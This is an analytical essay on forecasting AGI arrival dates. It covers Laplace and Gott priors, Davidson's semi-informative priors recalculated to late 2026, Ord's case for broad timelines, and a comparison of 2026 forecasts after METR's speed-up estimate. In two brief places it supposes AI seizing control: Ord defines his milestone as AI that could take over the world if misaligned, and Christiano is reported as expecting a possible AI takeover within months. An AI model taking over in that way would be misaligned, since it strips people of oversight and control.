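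### What waiting teaches

Someone who is unsure of the rate learns from every year in which nothing happens, unlike the player with the known die. *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) describes how, in a mixture of two constant rates, the overall rate falls over time and approaches the lower of the two. For the reader torn between average waits of 5 and 55 years, the overall rate starts at 1 in 9 per year. After ten years without transformative AI, it falls to 1 in 23, because she has become fairly confident that the expert with the longer estimate was right. After thirty years, it is 1 in 53. Laplace's rule, an old formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, uses the same kind of averaging over unknown rates.

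Her expected wait therefore grows as she waits. She begins by expecting 30 years on average, and ten years later she expects 48 more. This increase follows from her original belief if she learned nothing else in those ten years, so it is not an arbitrary change made to avoid being wrong. If she had also seen AI improve quickly during that time, that evidence could have outweighed the evidence from AI's failure to arrive.

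A constant rate is a strong assumption, since it implies that AGI is as likely to arrive in the first year as in any later year, provided it hasn't already arrived. If several separate breakthroughs must come one after another, arrival in the early years is much less likely. NIST's handbook describes the corresponding model for a machine whose spare parts take over in turn, so that its total life is the sum of the lives of the parts. Statisticians call the result an Erlang distribution. Suppose three breakthroughs remain and each takes ten years on average. The average total wait is still 30 years, but the chance of all three happening within ten years is only 8%, compared with 28% for a single breakthrough that takes 30 years on average.

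A person who knew that three breakthroughs remained would have a good argument against early arrival, but few people claim to know what work remains for AI. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce* suggests modelling the date with a mixture of Erlang distributions of different shapes, and its author admits having almost no idea how much more understanding AGI requires.

If a forecaster thinks one breakthrough and five breakthroughs are equally likely, she still expects three on average, but she now gives a 32% chance of AGI arriving within ten years, four times as high as when she was sure of three. Nearly all of that 32% comes from the possibility that only one breakthrough is left. Over forty years, the chance instead falls from 76% to 68%, because five breakthroughs would probably take longer than that. The essay adds reasons for a long tail that have little to do with the number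 of breakthroughs, including the collapse of civilisation and a lasting agreement not to build AGI.

### What survives of the slogan

Uncertainty is a reason to doubt any forecast that nearly rules out a range of dates, whether early or late. A forecaster who gives a 1% chance of arrival by the end of 2036 needs to know a great deal to justify that figure, and so does one who gives a 92% chance. If both become less confident in what they know but keep their medians, their estimates of that chance move closer together.

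The slogan is wrong if it means that the early and late sides of the distribution gain equal probability, or that early arrival always becomes more likely. It also doesn't specify which number to keep fixed. Keeping the median fixed is reasonable for someone who thinks her central estimate is unbiased but has been too sure of it. Someone with separate evidence that her estimate is biased should also move the median, making it later if enthusiasm caused the bias and earlier if she underrated recent progress.

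One reader who replied to the Forethought essay on broad timelines explained that taking other people's views into account makes his distribution somewhat wider and its median later, but also raises his probability of very short timelines. These changes are compatible. Suppose a forecaster moves her median from five years to seven and her log-spread from 1 to 1.5 (again, invented figures). The probability she gives to arrival within ten years falls from 76% to 59%, while the probability she gives to arrival within one year rises from 5% to 10%. She then has more reason to prepare for both a late arrival and one within the next year.

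All of these calculations start from a forecaster's existing median, mean or range of plausible rates, and show what happens when she becomes less sure. A person who has never formed an estimate has no distribution to widen, and needs some other way to choose a starting probability.

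## What to believe about arrival dates from near-ignorance

The traditional advice for someone with no information is to follow the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when she has no reason to think one more likely than another. This works for a die because everyone agrees there are six possibilities. But for arrival dates, the probabilities depend on how she divides up the future, as the earlier example of years and decades showed.

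### Equal chances for what?

Suppose someone believes only that AGI will arrive within the next 1,000 years. If she considers every year equally likely, the chance of arrival within ten years is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. But she might instead say that she doesn't know even the rough length of the wait, and consider waits of 1–10, 10–100 and 100–1,000 years equally likely. This spreads her probability evenly over the logarithm of the wait, and the chance of arrival within ten years becomes 33%.

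| What she treats as equally likely | Chance within ten years | Even chance of arrival by |
|---|---|---|
| Each year of the next 1,000 | 1% | 500 years |
| Each year of the next 100 | 10% | 50 years |
| Each equal step in the logarithm, from 1 to 1,000 years | 33% | 32 years |
| Each equal step in the logarithm, from one month to 1,000 years | 51% | 9 years |

The probabilities depend on the limits of the range as well as its scale, and we can't derive either from ignorance. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson advises spreading probability evenly only when there is a date by which the event will very probably have happened. Otherwise the end of the range is arbitrary, and so is the probability of each year within it.

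The same weakness affects Alexander's advice in Astral Codex Ten to give a statement a 50% probability when totally uncertain. "AGI will arrive by 2036" gets about 50% in the last row of the table and 1% in the first, and someone who is totally uncertain has no grounds for choosing between them. *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* states the general objection: "uncertainty is not evidence". A probability we don't know could still be one in a million.

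The 50% rule also gives strange results when applied to several technologies at once. Davidson supposes that in 2020 scientists and engineers were trying to build ten transformative technologies. Anyone who gave each a 50% chance of success within ten years would expect five to succeed, but Davidson expects fewer than one in twenty to succeed in that time. Alexander also made a more modest claim, that when people have no idea when something will happen, "sometimes the answer turns out to be 'soon'". That is true, but we can't tell from it how often that happens.

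### Learning from seventy years of failure

Even someone who knows very little about AI may know that researchers have been trying to build AGI since 1956, when a meeting at Dartmouth College launched the field, and that they have not yet done so. (Anyone who thinks current systems already qualify will consider the question settled. The calculations below are for people who set a higher bar.)

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for learning from such a record. He imagined an observer who knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen on each of the past N days. Laplace assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising every day, treated all values of that chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and updated them on what the observer had seen. The chance that the sun rises tomorrow is then

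(N + 1) ÷ (N + 2)

This is the fraction of days with a sunrise that the observer would have counted if she had started with two imaginary days, one with a sunrise and one without.

For AGI, each "sunrise" is another year of failure. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 of them, so the chance of a 65th was 65/66. The chance of failing in all sixteen years to the end of 2036 was

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

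or 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of success.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached almost the same rule by a different route. Someone who comes across a thing at a random moment in its lifetime has a 50% chance of arriving in the first half, so there is a 50% chance that it will last at least as long again. More generally, the chance that it ends within k years is k ÷ (age + k). At the end of 2026 the search for AGI is 70 years old, so Gott's rule gives it a 12.5% chance of ending within ten years, and Laplace's gives 12.3%. Gott's 95% range for the remaining wait is from under two years to about 2,700 years.

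Gott also relies on the principle of indifference, because he treats every moment in the search as equally likely to be the present one. But far more people ask about AI dates now than in 1960. If their number doubles every five years until AGI arrives, half of all the people who ever ask will do so in the last five years. Someone who thinks of herself as a random asker should therefore expect AGI much sooner than someone who thinks of herself as living in a random year.

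Davidson makes a different objection, that this reasoning ignores what people already know. It implies that a month-old building will probably stand for about another month, which is absurd because people know that most buildings last far longer. Laplace's rule has the same flaw when applied to AGI. In 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. If each attempt lasts a month instead of a year, the chance within ten years becomes 99%. Even people who know nothing about AI know that ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed so quickly.

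### Adding a little information

Davidson therefore asks what a slightly better informed person should believe. She went into isolation in 1956, and since then has received only a yearly report on how much effort is going into AI and whether AGI exists yet. His definition of AGI adds the condition that it must cost no more than paying a human to do the same work. He keeps Laplace's picture of repeated trials, each with the same unknown chance of success, but lets the forecaster choose four things:

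- **The first-trial probability, f.** This is the chance that the first trial succeeds, as judged before anyone has tried. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2.
- **The number of virtual successes.** This controls how quickly the forecaster lowers her estimate as failures accumulate. Laplace's rule uses one. Since a sunrise here stands for a year without AGI, the virtual success is the imaginary day without a sunrise.
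- **The start date.** Failures before this date don't count.
- **The definition of a trial.** It can be a year, or a certain amount of research or computing.

With one virtual success, the formula follows from Laplace's imaginary observations. Setting f at 1/300 is like having already seen one success and 299 failures, and in general there are 1/f − 1 virtual failures. After N real failures, the chance that the next trial also fails is

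(1/f − 1 + N) ÷ (1/f + N)

When this is multiplied out over k trials in a row, each denominator cancels the next numerator, as in the sum for 2036 above. The chance that all k trials fail is (1/f − 1 + N) ÷ (1/f − 1 + N + k), and subtracting it from one gives

chance of success within k more trials = k ÷ (1/f − 1 + N + k)

The table applies the formula to calendar years, counting from 1956.

| First-trial probability | AGI by the end of 2036, as judged at the end of 2020 (N = 64, k = 16) | As judged at the end of 2026 (N = 70, k = 10) |
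|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 8% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1/3,000 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

No value of f raises the chance at the end of 2026 above 12.5%. To get 50% from near-ignorance, a forecaster would have to ignore most of the seventy years, for example by starting the count in 2020 and using Laplace's rule, which gives 59%.

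The more virtual successes a forecaster assumes, the surer she is at the start about how difficult the task is. Suppose she starts with a first-trial probability of 1/100 and then sees 50 failures. With one virtual success, her estimate for the next year falls to 1/150. With a tenth of a virtual success it falls to 1/600, because she began by suspecting that AGI was either very easy or extremely hard, and 50 failures have nearly ruled out "very easy". With ten it falls only to 1/105. Davidson finds the drop to 1/600 too large and the drop to 1/105 too small, and prefers between a half and one virtual success. At his central value of f, using a half instead of one lowers the 2021 estimate only from 4.2% to 3.6%.

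The effect of the start date depends on how years are weighted. A sceptic could start the count in 5000 BC, because people have been trying to automate their work since society began. If every year counts equally, this reduces the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%, whatever the value of f. But a year in ancient Egypt was less likely to produce AGI than 2015 was. If each year counts in proportion to the technological or economic progress made in it, the whole period from 5000 BC to 1956 is worth only about 140 to 220 modern years. With f at 1/100, the early start then lowers the chance from 9% to between 4% and 5%.

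### Choosing the first-trial probability

Most of the result therefore depends on f. Davidson estimates it from four reference classes.

The reference class he considers most relevant is ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He lists 11 successes in science and technology, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, he adjusts downwards to a conservative estimate of 1/300. That implies a 25% chance of AGI in the first century of research and an even chance within about three centuries. His optimistic estimate from the same class is 1/50. He thinks anything below 1/3,000 would be hard to defend, since it would give a well-funded field less than a 3% chance of reaching one of its main goals in a hundred years.

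The second class is the ten technologies mentioned above. If we should expect fewer than one in twenty of them to succeed within a decade, f should be below about 1/100. The third is technology that transforms work and society. Assuming that this has happened twice, and that recent years count for more because technology has advanced faster, he gets an upper limit of 1/130. The last is famous mathematical conjectures, which mathematicians resolved at a rate of about 1 in 170 per year. This class has the best data of the four, but he considers it the least informative because proving a conjecture is not much like building AGI.

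He takes a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100 from these, with a central value of 1/300. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and says that reasonable people could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more. The choice of classes is also debatable. Reviewers suggested others, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, which would presumably have given a lower value.

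### Counting researchers and computing power

A calendar year counts as one trial whether ten people or ten thousand are working on AI. To account for the amount of research, Davidson also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI. He sets the chance per trial so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for US research between 1930 and 2014, gets the same results as it would with calendar-year trials. But the number of peer-reviewed AI papers had been growing at about 11% a year, so he treats each year of AI research as worth about two and a half ordinary years. This adds past failures as well as future trials, so with f at 1/300 the chance by 2036 only doubles, from 4% to 8%.

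His third kind of trial is a 1% increase in the compute, or number of arithmetic operations, used to train the largest AI system so far. In 2020 the largest was OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations and about $4.6 million to train. He assumed that by 2036 computing would be a hundred times cheaper and the largest training run would cost between $100 million and $100 billion.

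| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

These are Davidson's chances of AGI by the end of 2036, judged from the end of 2020. The central and high figures for compute already give half their weight to a late start date. For his overall estimate, he put 30% of his initial weight on each kind of trial and 10% on AGI being impossible. He then shifted weight away from the versions that had given AGI a high chance of arriving by 2020. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. Cautious choices gave 1% by 2036, and aggressive ones gave 18%. Karnofsky later used these figures to argue about who bears the burden of proof.

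### Recounting the compute trials

Training runs use far more compute than when Davidson wrote, so his compute figures need recalculating. His method converts growth in compute into an equivalent growth in research effort. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given score on an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years. Davidson estimated that total research effort roughly doubled over the same period, and concluded that one doubling of research effort is worth about five doublings of compute. An ordinary field takes about 16 years to double its total research effort, so a 32-fold increase in compute, which is five doublings, counts as about 16 years of research in an ordinary field.

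Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, the version on the funder's current website, lists the starting assumptions. From one dollar's worth of computing in 1956 to GPT-3, compute grew by a factor of nearly 10¹⁸, which is worth 193 ordinary years. Suppose that by the end of 2026 the largest run used 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-3 (an illustrative figure). Six calendar years have then added another 33 ordinary years of failure. If the largest run doubles in size every year until the end of 2036, 33 more will follow, and with f at 1/300 the chance of success is

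33 ÷ (299 + 193 + 33 + 33) = 5.9%

Davidson also tried using biology to set f for the compute trials. His "lifetime" version assumes a 50% chance of AGI by the time a training run uses 10²⁴ operations, his rough estimate of what a human brain performs in its first 30 years. His "evolution" version assumes a 50% chance by 10⁴¹ operations, an estimate of what all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed, and ignores training runs below 10²¹ operations. He did not literally believe either version but thought they were useful for comparison. The next table compares his results with the recount.

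| How f is set | 2021 estimate, $100 million run by 2036 | 2021 estimate, $100 billion run by 2036 | End of 2026, largest run doubles yearly | End of 2026, largest run triples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From research effort | 7% | 13% | 6% | 9% |
| Lifetime | 9% | 16% | 7% | 11% |
| Evolution | 13% | 22% | 11% | 16% |

The exact growth in compute since GPT-3 matters little. Assuming 10,000-fold growth instead of 1,000-fold lowers every figure in the last two columns by less than one percentage point. Future growth matters much more, because each further increase in compute is another chance of success. If companies can't keep doubling the size of their largest runs, the compute figures will fall towards the calendar-year figures.

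Repeating Davidson's overall calculation with these figures and his central weights gives a 5% to 6% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, down from 8%. He had calculated that his central estimate would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025.

### Is AI research a series of trials?

Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a visual guide to the report, describes the report's model as a sequence of Bernoulli trials, which are attempts that each succeed or fail with the same probability. A commenter on the guide's LessWrong copy denied that AI research had a clear-cut first trial with a sensible probability, let alone one that bears on all the later trials, and called the prior "useless".

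A forecaster using the formula does not need to identify the first trial, because the result depends only on the sum of 1/f and N. Someone who started at 1/10 and has seen ten failures is in the same position as someone who started at 1/20 and has seen none. The forecaster needs only a chance for the coming year and a view of how fast it should fall if nothing happens. But the four reference classes are a weak basis for choosing that chance.

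The earlier objection to constant rates, that several breakthroughs may have to come first, also applies to this model. Davidson tested this by assuming that AGI requires several separate achievements, while keeping the chance of AGI in the first hundred years at 25%. His 2021 estimate for calendar years then rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements, and to 6.9% with a hundred. The requirement makes success in the early decades less likely, so keeping the same total over a century shifts probability to the later decades.

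That result depends on not knowing how many of the achievements remain. Laplace's rule gave a single achievement a 20% chance by 2036. If we knew that two independent achievements were still missing after 64 years of trying, the chance of getting both by then would be 4%, and for three it would be 0.8%. A sceptic who can name three such gaps and show that they are independent has a strong argument, but it is no longer an argument from ignorance. Independence is also hard to meet as a condition, because one advance, such as a better training method, may close several gaps at once.

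Davidson argues that other reasonable distributions would change his answer by less than a factor of two if the forecaster kept the same views about the difficulty of AGI, the meaning of past failures and the growth of effort. He admits that the argument is not conclusive. In the report's summary, he names f as the main source of variation in the answer. The model leaves out the possibility of a war or a ban on AI research, either of which would change the chance per trial.

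### Does ignorance favour "not this decade"?

A sceptic might reply that these calculations prove her right. Almost every version gives AGI less than a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2036, and the central ones give it between about 3% and 16%. So someone who knows almost nothing should think AGI probably won't arrive by then.

She is right about that, and her argument is better than the inference from unreliable forecasts because it starts from a fact about the world, that ambitious research seldom succeeds in any particular decade. It also counts against the view that total uncertainty justifies a 50% chance of AGI by 2036.

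However, the same reasoning applies to every later decade. With f at 1/300 and calendar-year trials, the chance of arrival between 2037 and 2046 is 2.5%, slightly lower than the 2.6% for the ten years before. The chance by 2100 is 17%, and it doesn't reach 50% until the 2390s. A sceptic who uses this prior to dismiss 2036 can't also use it to support her guess of 2060.

The long record of failure also doesn't make the chance negligible. If f is 1/300, seventy years of failure have lowered the chance for the coming year only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. To get the chance by the end of 2036 below 1%, a forecaster using calendar years needs a first-trial probability of less than about 1/920. She would then have to defend the strong claim that in 1956 it was already reasonable to expect AGI to take more than nine centuries.

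The larger problem for the sceptic is that we have more evidence than this. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. If AI progress since 1956 is ten times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't, the odds become 10 to 19, or a 34% chance. If it is a tenth as likely, the chance falls to 0.5%. Davidson meant his figure as a starting point for this kind of revision, and in 2021 he saw evidence on both sides. Surveys of experts gave higher chances than his, but AI systems were then nowhere near able to run a company, write a novel or conduct scientific research, which he took as a reason to lower the chance for the next few years. Some of that list is now out of date, but the person in isolation wouldn't know, because her yearly reports don't cover what AI can do.

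## How widely informed forecasters spread their estimates

A forecaster starting from near-ignorance would give AGI roughly a one in twenty chance of arriving by the end of 2036. People who follow AI closely have far more evidence. Most of the forecasters below think early arrival is much more likely than that, though few claim to know even the decade in which AGI will arrive.

### Forecasts from 2026

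The table collects some of their estimates. Ord gave his own estimate and Kokotajlo's in the Forethought essay in March 2026, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave his in reply. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed LEAP, its panel of experts, in April and May and reported the answers in *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*. The last two estimates, both from November, come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) and *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead and Kokotajlo all work at the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*.

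| Forecaster | What is to arrive | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, March | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks ("expert-level AI" below) | Median 2030, 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Ord, March | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038, 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
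| Greenblatt, in reply to Ord | Full automation of AI research and development | About 25% within two and a half years, 50% within five |
| LEAP experts, April–May | AI that most of the panel agrees is AGI | Median 2050 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Expert-level AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November | AI that can take over AI research from people | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |

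These estimates are for different events, so part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 is not disagreement. The LEAP panel's definition of AGI requires a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Panellists forecast the year when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists, which could be well after it first does. But they named a year assuming that this happens before 2100, so the median leaves out any chance they gave to a later date or to never.

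The AI Futures Project's November forecast is also conditional, because it assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. Anyone who thinks a pause or a treaty is possible should add some probability to later dates.

Other forecasters don't define AGI. The investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report*, for example, predicted "AGI 2027" in October 2026. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether anyone will be able to score that prediction, Lee (2026) contrasts it with LEAP's definition, which even limits the system's cost to five times a person's.

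Forecasters have given wide distributions before. Ord reproduces leading estimates that the research group Epoch AI compiled in 2023, and every one has an 80% interval at least 50 years wide. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023 about when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers moved about 30% closer in one year, but their 80% intervals still ran from years to centuries.

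### How "long" timelines became short

Toner's essay on the shrinking of "long" timelines describes a change among both forecasters with short timelines and those with long ones. Ord's example of a forecaster with long timelines is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. Before ChatGPT, a median about 20 years away would have been at the edge of what people called short. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average forecast of the time left until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five within five years.

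Ord takes this as a sign that experts on both sides respond to evidence. It also shows that many informed people were once far too confident that AGI was distant. That doesn't mean today's dates are still too late. A forecaster who expects next year's evidence to make her date earlier should move it now, and after that her next date could be earlier or later. Kokotajlo's median for expert-level AI moved later in 2025, from 2028 in April to 2030 in November, and in January 2026 he put it at the end of 2030.

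### Why a single year misleads

Ord splits Kokotajlo's March distribution for the arrival of expert-level AI by US presidential term. It puts a 28% chance on the current term, which ends in January 2029, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that, and 24% on any later date. A minister who heard only the median, 2030, would probably plan for the next term. That is the most likely term, but Kokotajlo thought there was a 65% chance that the AI would arrive in a different one. A plan made only for 2030 would leave her unprepared if AI came early and would waste the extra time if it came late.

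Ord expects nearly everyone who hears "4 years" to understand something like "between 3 and 5 years". He thinks a policymaker who grasped the full distribution would instead say that the forecaster has no idea when it will happen, that it could be next year or six presidential terms away, and that there is a one in five chance it will fall outside even that range. He grants that "no idea" understates how much information the distribution contains, but he considers this summary much better than a single number.

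In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues added a note to their scenario, *AI 2027* (2025), explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published it and that their medians were somewhat later. By then many news outlets had reported 2027 as a firm prediction, which could damage their credibility if the scenario's events don't happen that year.

### Ord's argument from disagreement

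Ord concludes that nobody should hold a narrow distribution over AI timelines. Intelligent, well-informed people still disagree about the date, and they draw on evidence and rules of thumb from different fields that no one person is well placed to judge. Someone confident in a narrow range has to think it very unlikely that people with estimates outside it see the matter more clearly than she does. But Ord points out that if two people are equally good judges, the other person sees more clearly half the time. He adds that many experts have broad distributions, so adopting any one expert's view would usually mean adopting a broad distribution too.

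Two hypothetical experts illustrate what the argument requires. The early expert's median estimate of the wait for expert-level AI is four years, and the late expert's is 24 years. Both are fairly confident, and each one's estimate follows a lognormal distribution with a log-spread of 0.5.

| Weight on the early and late expert | Median wait | 80% interval | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
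| 100% and 0% | 4 years | 2 to 8 years | 67% |
| 90% and 10% | 4.3 years | 2 to 13 years | 61% |
| 50% and 50% | 10 years | 3 to 37 years | 34% |
| 10% and 90% | 22 years | 8 to 44 years | 7% |
| 0% and 100% | 24 years | 13 to 46 years | 0.1% |

A reader who trusts both experts equally ends up with an 80% interval of 3 to 37 years, far wider than either expert's. Ord suggests doing something similar with real forecasters. He thinks it would be reasonable to mix the 2023 distributions of Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra for when AI will be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs.

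The table also shows that deferring to others can make an estimate earlier as well as later, since it moves the late expert earlier and the early expert later. In November 2026 it would have pushed the AI Futures Project towards later dates, and it would push anyone who shares the LEAP median towards earlier ones. The effect is largest for people who had nearly ruled out an outcome. If the late expert gives the early expert's view only 10% of the weight, the probability she assigns to arrival within five years rises from about one in a thousand to one in fifteen.

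Greenblatt agreed with Ord's apparent thesis but said that deferring to other experts lengthens his timelines only slightly. He thinks there are good arguments for his view, though he admits that they are not clear-cut and that experts have reached no consensus. His position is roughly that of the early expert who gives others 10% of the weight. Her median hardly moves, while the late end of her interval goes from 8 years to 13. So a person can take disagreement seriously and keep an early median, but only if she has grounds for trusting her own judgement more than other people's.

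### Are the forecasters peers?

Recent results give some reason to weight groups of forecasters unequally. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done quite well. Todd says he also expected too little progress, although he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility.

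Given this record, people with early dates deserve more than equal weight, and superforecasters deserve less on this subject, despite their success in geopolitics. But the scores cover a single stretch of rapid progress and concern only what AI could do a year or so ahead. Much of the disagreement about arrival dates is over a later step, which Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, identifies as the jump from AI that outperforms people at AI research to AI that matches experts in virtually everything. Many people with long timelines think this jump will be slow because AI developers will need data from fields outside AI research, which takes time to collect. A forecaster who was right about every benchmark of the past two years could still be wrong about how long this jump will take.

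### Shared evidence and shared mistakes

Ord's argument does not need forecasters whose errors are independent. If their errors were independent and no more likely to be early than late, the right response would be a narrow distribution, even if the forecasters disagreed widely. Suppose each of 16 forecasters is typically off by a factor of 2.7 (a log-spread of 1). Averaging the logarithms of their estimates would reduce the typical error to a factor of about 1.3.

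AI forecasters' estimates are not independent, because forecasters read the same papers and borrow from one another. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) explains that Kokotajlo assumed a slower rate of improvement in AI coding help partly because he was deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt. Kokotajlo also became more confident because three methods of extrapolation gave him much the same date. But he had chosen the inputs to all three, and the update acknowledges that its authors might have picked inputs that confirmed what they already believed.

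Greenblatt usually states probabilities close to the ones he would give without deferring to anyone, so that others do not count the same opinion twice. If every forecaster published a blend of everyone else's estimates, they would seem to agree more and more without having learned anything.

The November revisions had a common source as well. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. The AI Futures Project names METR's report as the biggest single influence on its new forecast. Mowshowitz includes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the researcher Paul Christiano among those revising their views at the same time. Patel now expects superintelligence by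 2030, and Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. If METR's figure is too high, several of these forecasts are probably too early for the same reason.

There is still a case for a broad distribution, but on different grounds from those Ord gives. If forecasters all relied on the same few measurements, a reader would have good reason for doubt even if they agreed perfectly. The spread of opinion alone doesn't determine how early or late her median should be.

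### Moved more than narrowed

Evidence from 2026 has moved estimates a long way. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that in April Kokotajlo and Lifland brought their medians for expert-level AI forward by about a year and a half, because AI agents had become better at coding faster than they expected. In March, Kokotajlo had given such AI a 27% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. By November, he and his colleagues gave it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. That puts a lot of probability in the following fourteen months, so the middle of this group's distribution has narrowed.

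It is doubtful that the range should have narrowed so much, because the same group had just been badly surprised. In August they felt "somewhat more confident" in their forecasts, thanks to better models and evidence. They estimate from METR's report that AI's contribution alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. In August, even the team's most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. METR's estimate is rough, and forecasters who make many predictions will sometimes see a 4% event. Still, the surprise suggests that a forecaster's stated range can be too narrow even three months ahead.

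Halstead had tried to allow for this kind of error. His version of the model gave a 70% chance that by January 2030 a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035. He found that too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Humility led him to give early arrival a lower probability, as it should for someone whose median is already early, but the next big piece of evidence supported earlier arrival.

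The AI Futures Project told a reader that another year of data should on average reduce uncertainty about AI timelines, but could also increase it. If progress is slower than expected, the forecast shifts towards later decades, when computing power and the number of researchers will probably be growing more slowly, and the probability spreads over more years.

Forecasters' estimates still differ widely. LEAP's experts answered months before METR's report and may have changed their minds since. Ord's median was still 2038 in July. Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but within weeks he argued that people were revising their dates too quickly. He thinks the report is evidence about how fast AI can automate AI research, but not about whether that automation leads to superintelligence, so a person who doubted the second step in October had no new reason to believe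 in it in November. Mowshowitz thinks it is clearly a mistake to give superintelligence in 2027 a negligible chance, but he also worries that some people now treat it as the expected outcome. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody slowed AI down and nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028.

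## Whether claims that AI is near are long-range forecasts

Much of the disagreement at the end of 2026 is about the next two or three years, well short of the ten years that would make a forecast long-range. The second premise of the sceptical argument, that a claim of early arrival is a long-range forecast, therefore looks plainly false. But sceptics may mean that the event depends on discoveries nobody has made, or is unlike anything forecasters have seen before, and either can be true of an event three years away.

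### Years, discoveries and unfamiliar events

An event can be distant in one of these ways without being distant in the others. Astronomers can predict the solar eclipse of September 2090 almost to the minute. It is many years off, but predicting it takes no new discoveries and it will resemble thousands of earlier eclipses. In 1933, Szilard could not predict when the first chain reaction would happen because he had yet to discover which element would sustain one. In July 1945, the physicists at Los Alamos were days away from testing the first atomic bomb and had made the discoveries they needed, but nobody had ever set off anything like it. Their bets on its power ranged from zero to the equivalent of 45,000 tons of TNT.

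Claims about AI differ in the same ways.

| Claim made at the end of 2026 | Years ahead | Discoveries still needed | Similar past events |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will complete month-long software tasks by the end of 2027 | 1 | Probably none | Several years of steady growth in task length |
| Transformative AI will arrive by the end of 2029 | 3 | Disputed | None |
| Transformative AI will not arrive before 2050 | 23 | Disputed | None |

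Tetlock and the other researchers who scored old forecasts sorted them by how many years ahead they reached. Their results count directly against confidence that transformative AI won't arrive before 2050, but hardly bear on the forecast that it will arrive by 2029. They also don't count against a sceptic who says only that it won't arrive by 2029, since her forecast covers the same period as the one she rejects.

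An early survey by Katja Grace and colleagues shows how unstable longer forecasts can be. They questioned 352 researchers who had presented work at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. One randomly chosen group estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and its combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this within 44 years. The other group estimated when machines could take over every occupation, which is nearly the same event, and its forecast gave the same chance within 121 years. That group had first answered questions about particular jobs, which may have made its estimate later. If a few earlier questions can move a forecast by 77 years, that forecast can't justify much confidence about 2050.

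The sceptical argument therefore uses "long-range" in two senses. The evidence for its first premise comes from forecasts made many years ahead, while the claim about 2029 is long-range only because it concerns an unprecedented event that may depend on discoveries not yet made. A sceptic could repair the argument by showing that forecasts of such events also fail when the date is close.

### What AI could not do within two years

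Yudkowsky asked a panel of AI researchers to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years. The question covered a short period, but it tested how well they could predict progress that depended on discoveries nobody had made yet. After a silence, the panel gave two tentative answers, one of which was a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas. The best system had recently scored between 50 and 60%.

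The Winograd prediction came true. Another system soon reached as much as 70%, but none reached 80% within the two years. Later in 2019, a language model scored 90%. Anyone who had taken the panellist's answer to mean that the problem was far from solved would have been wrong within another year.

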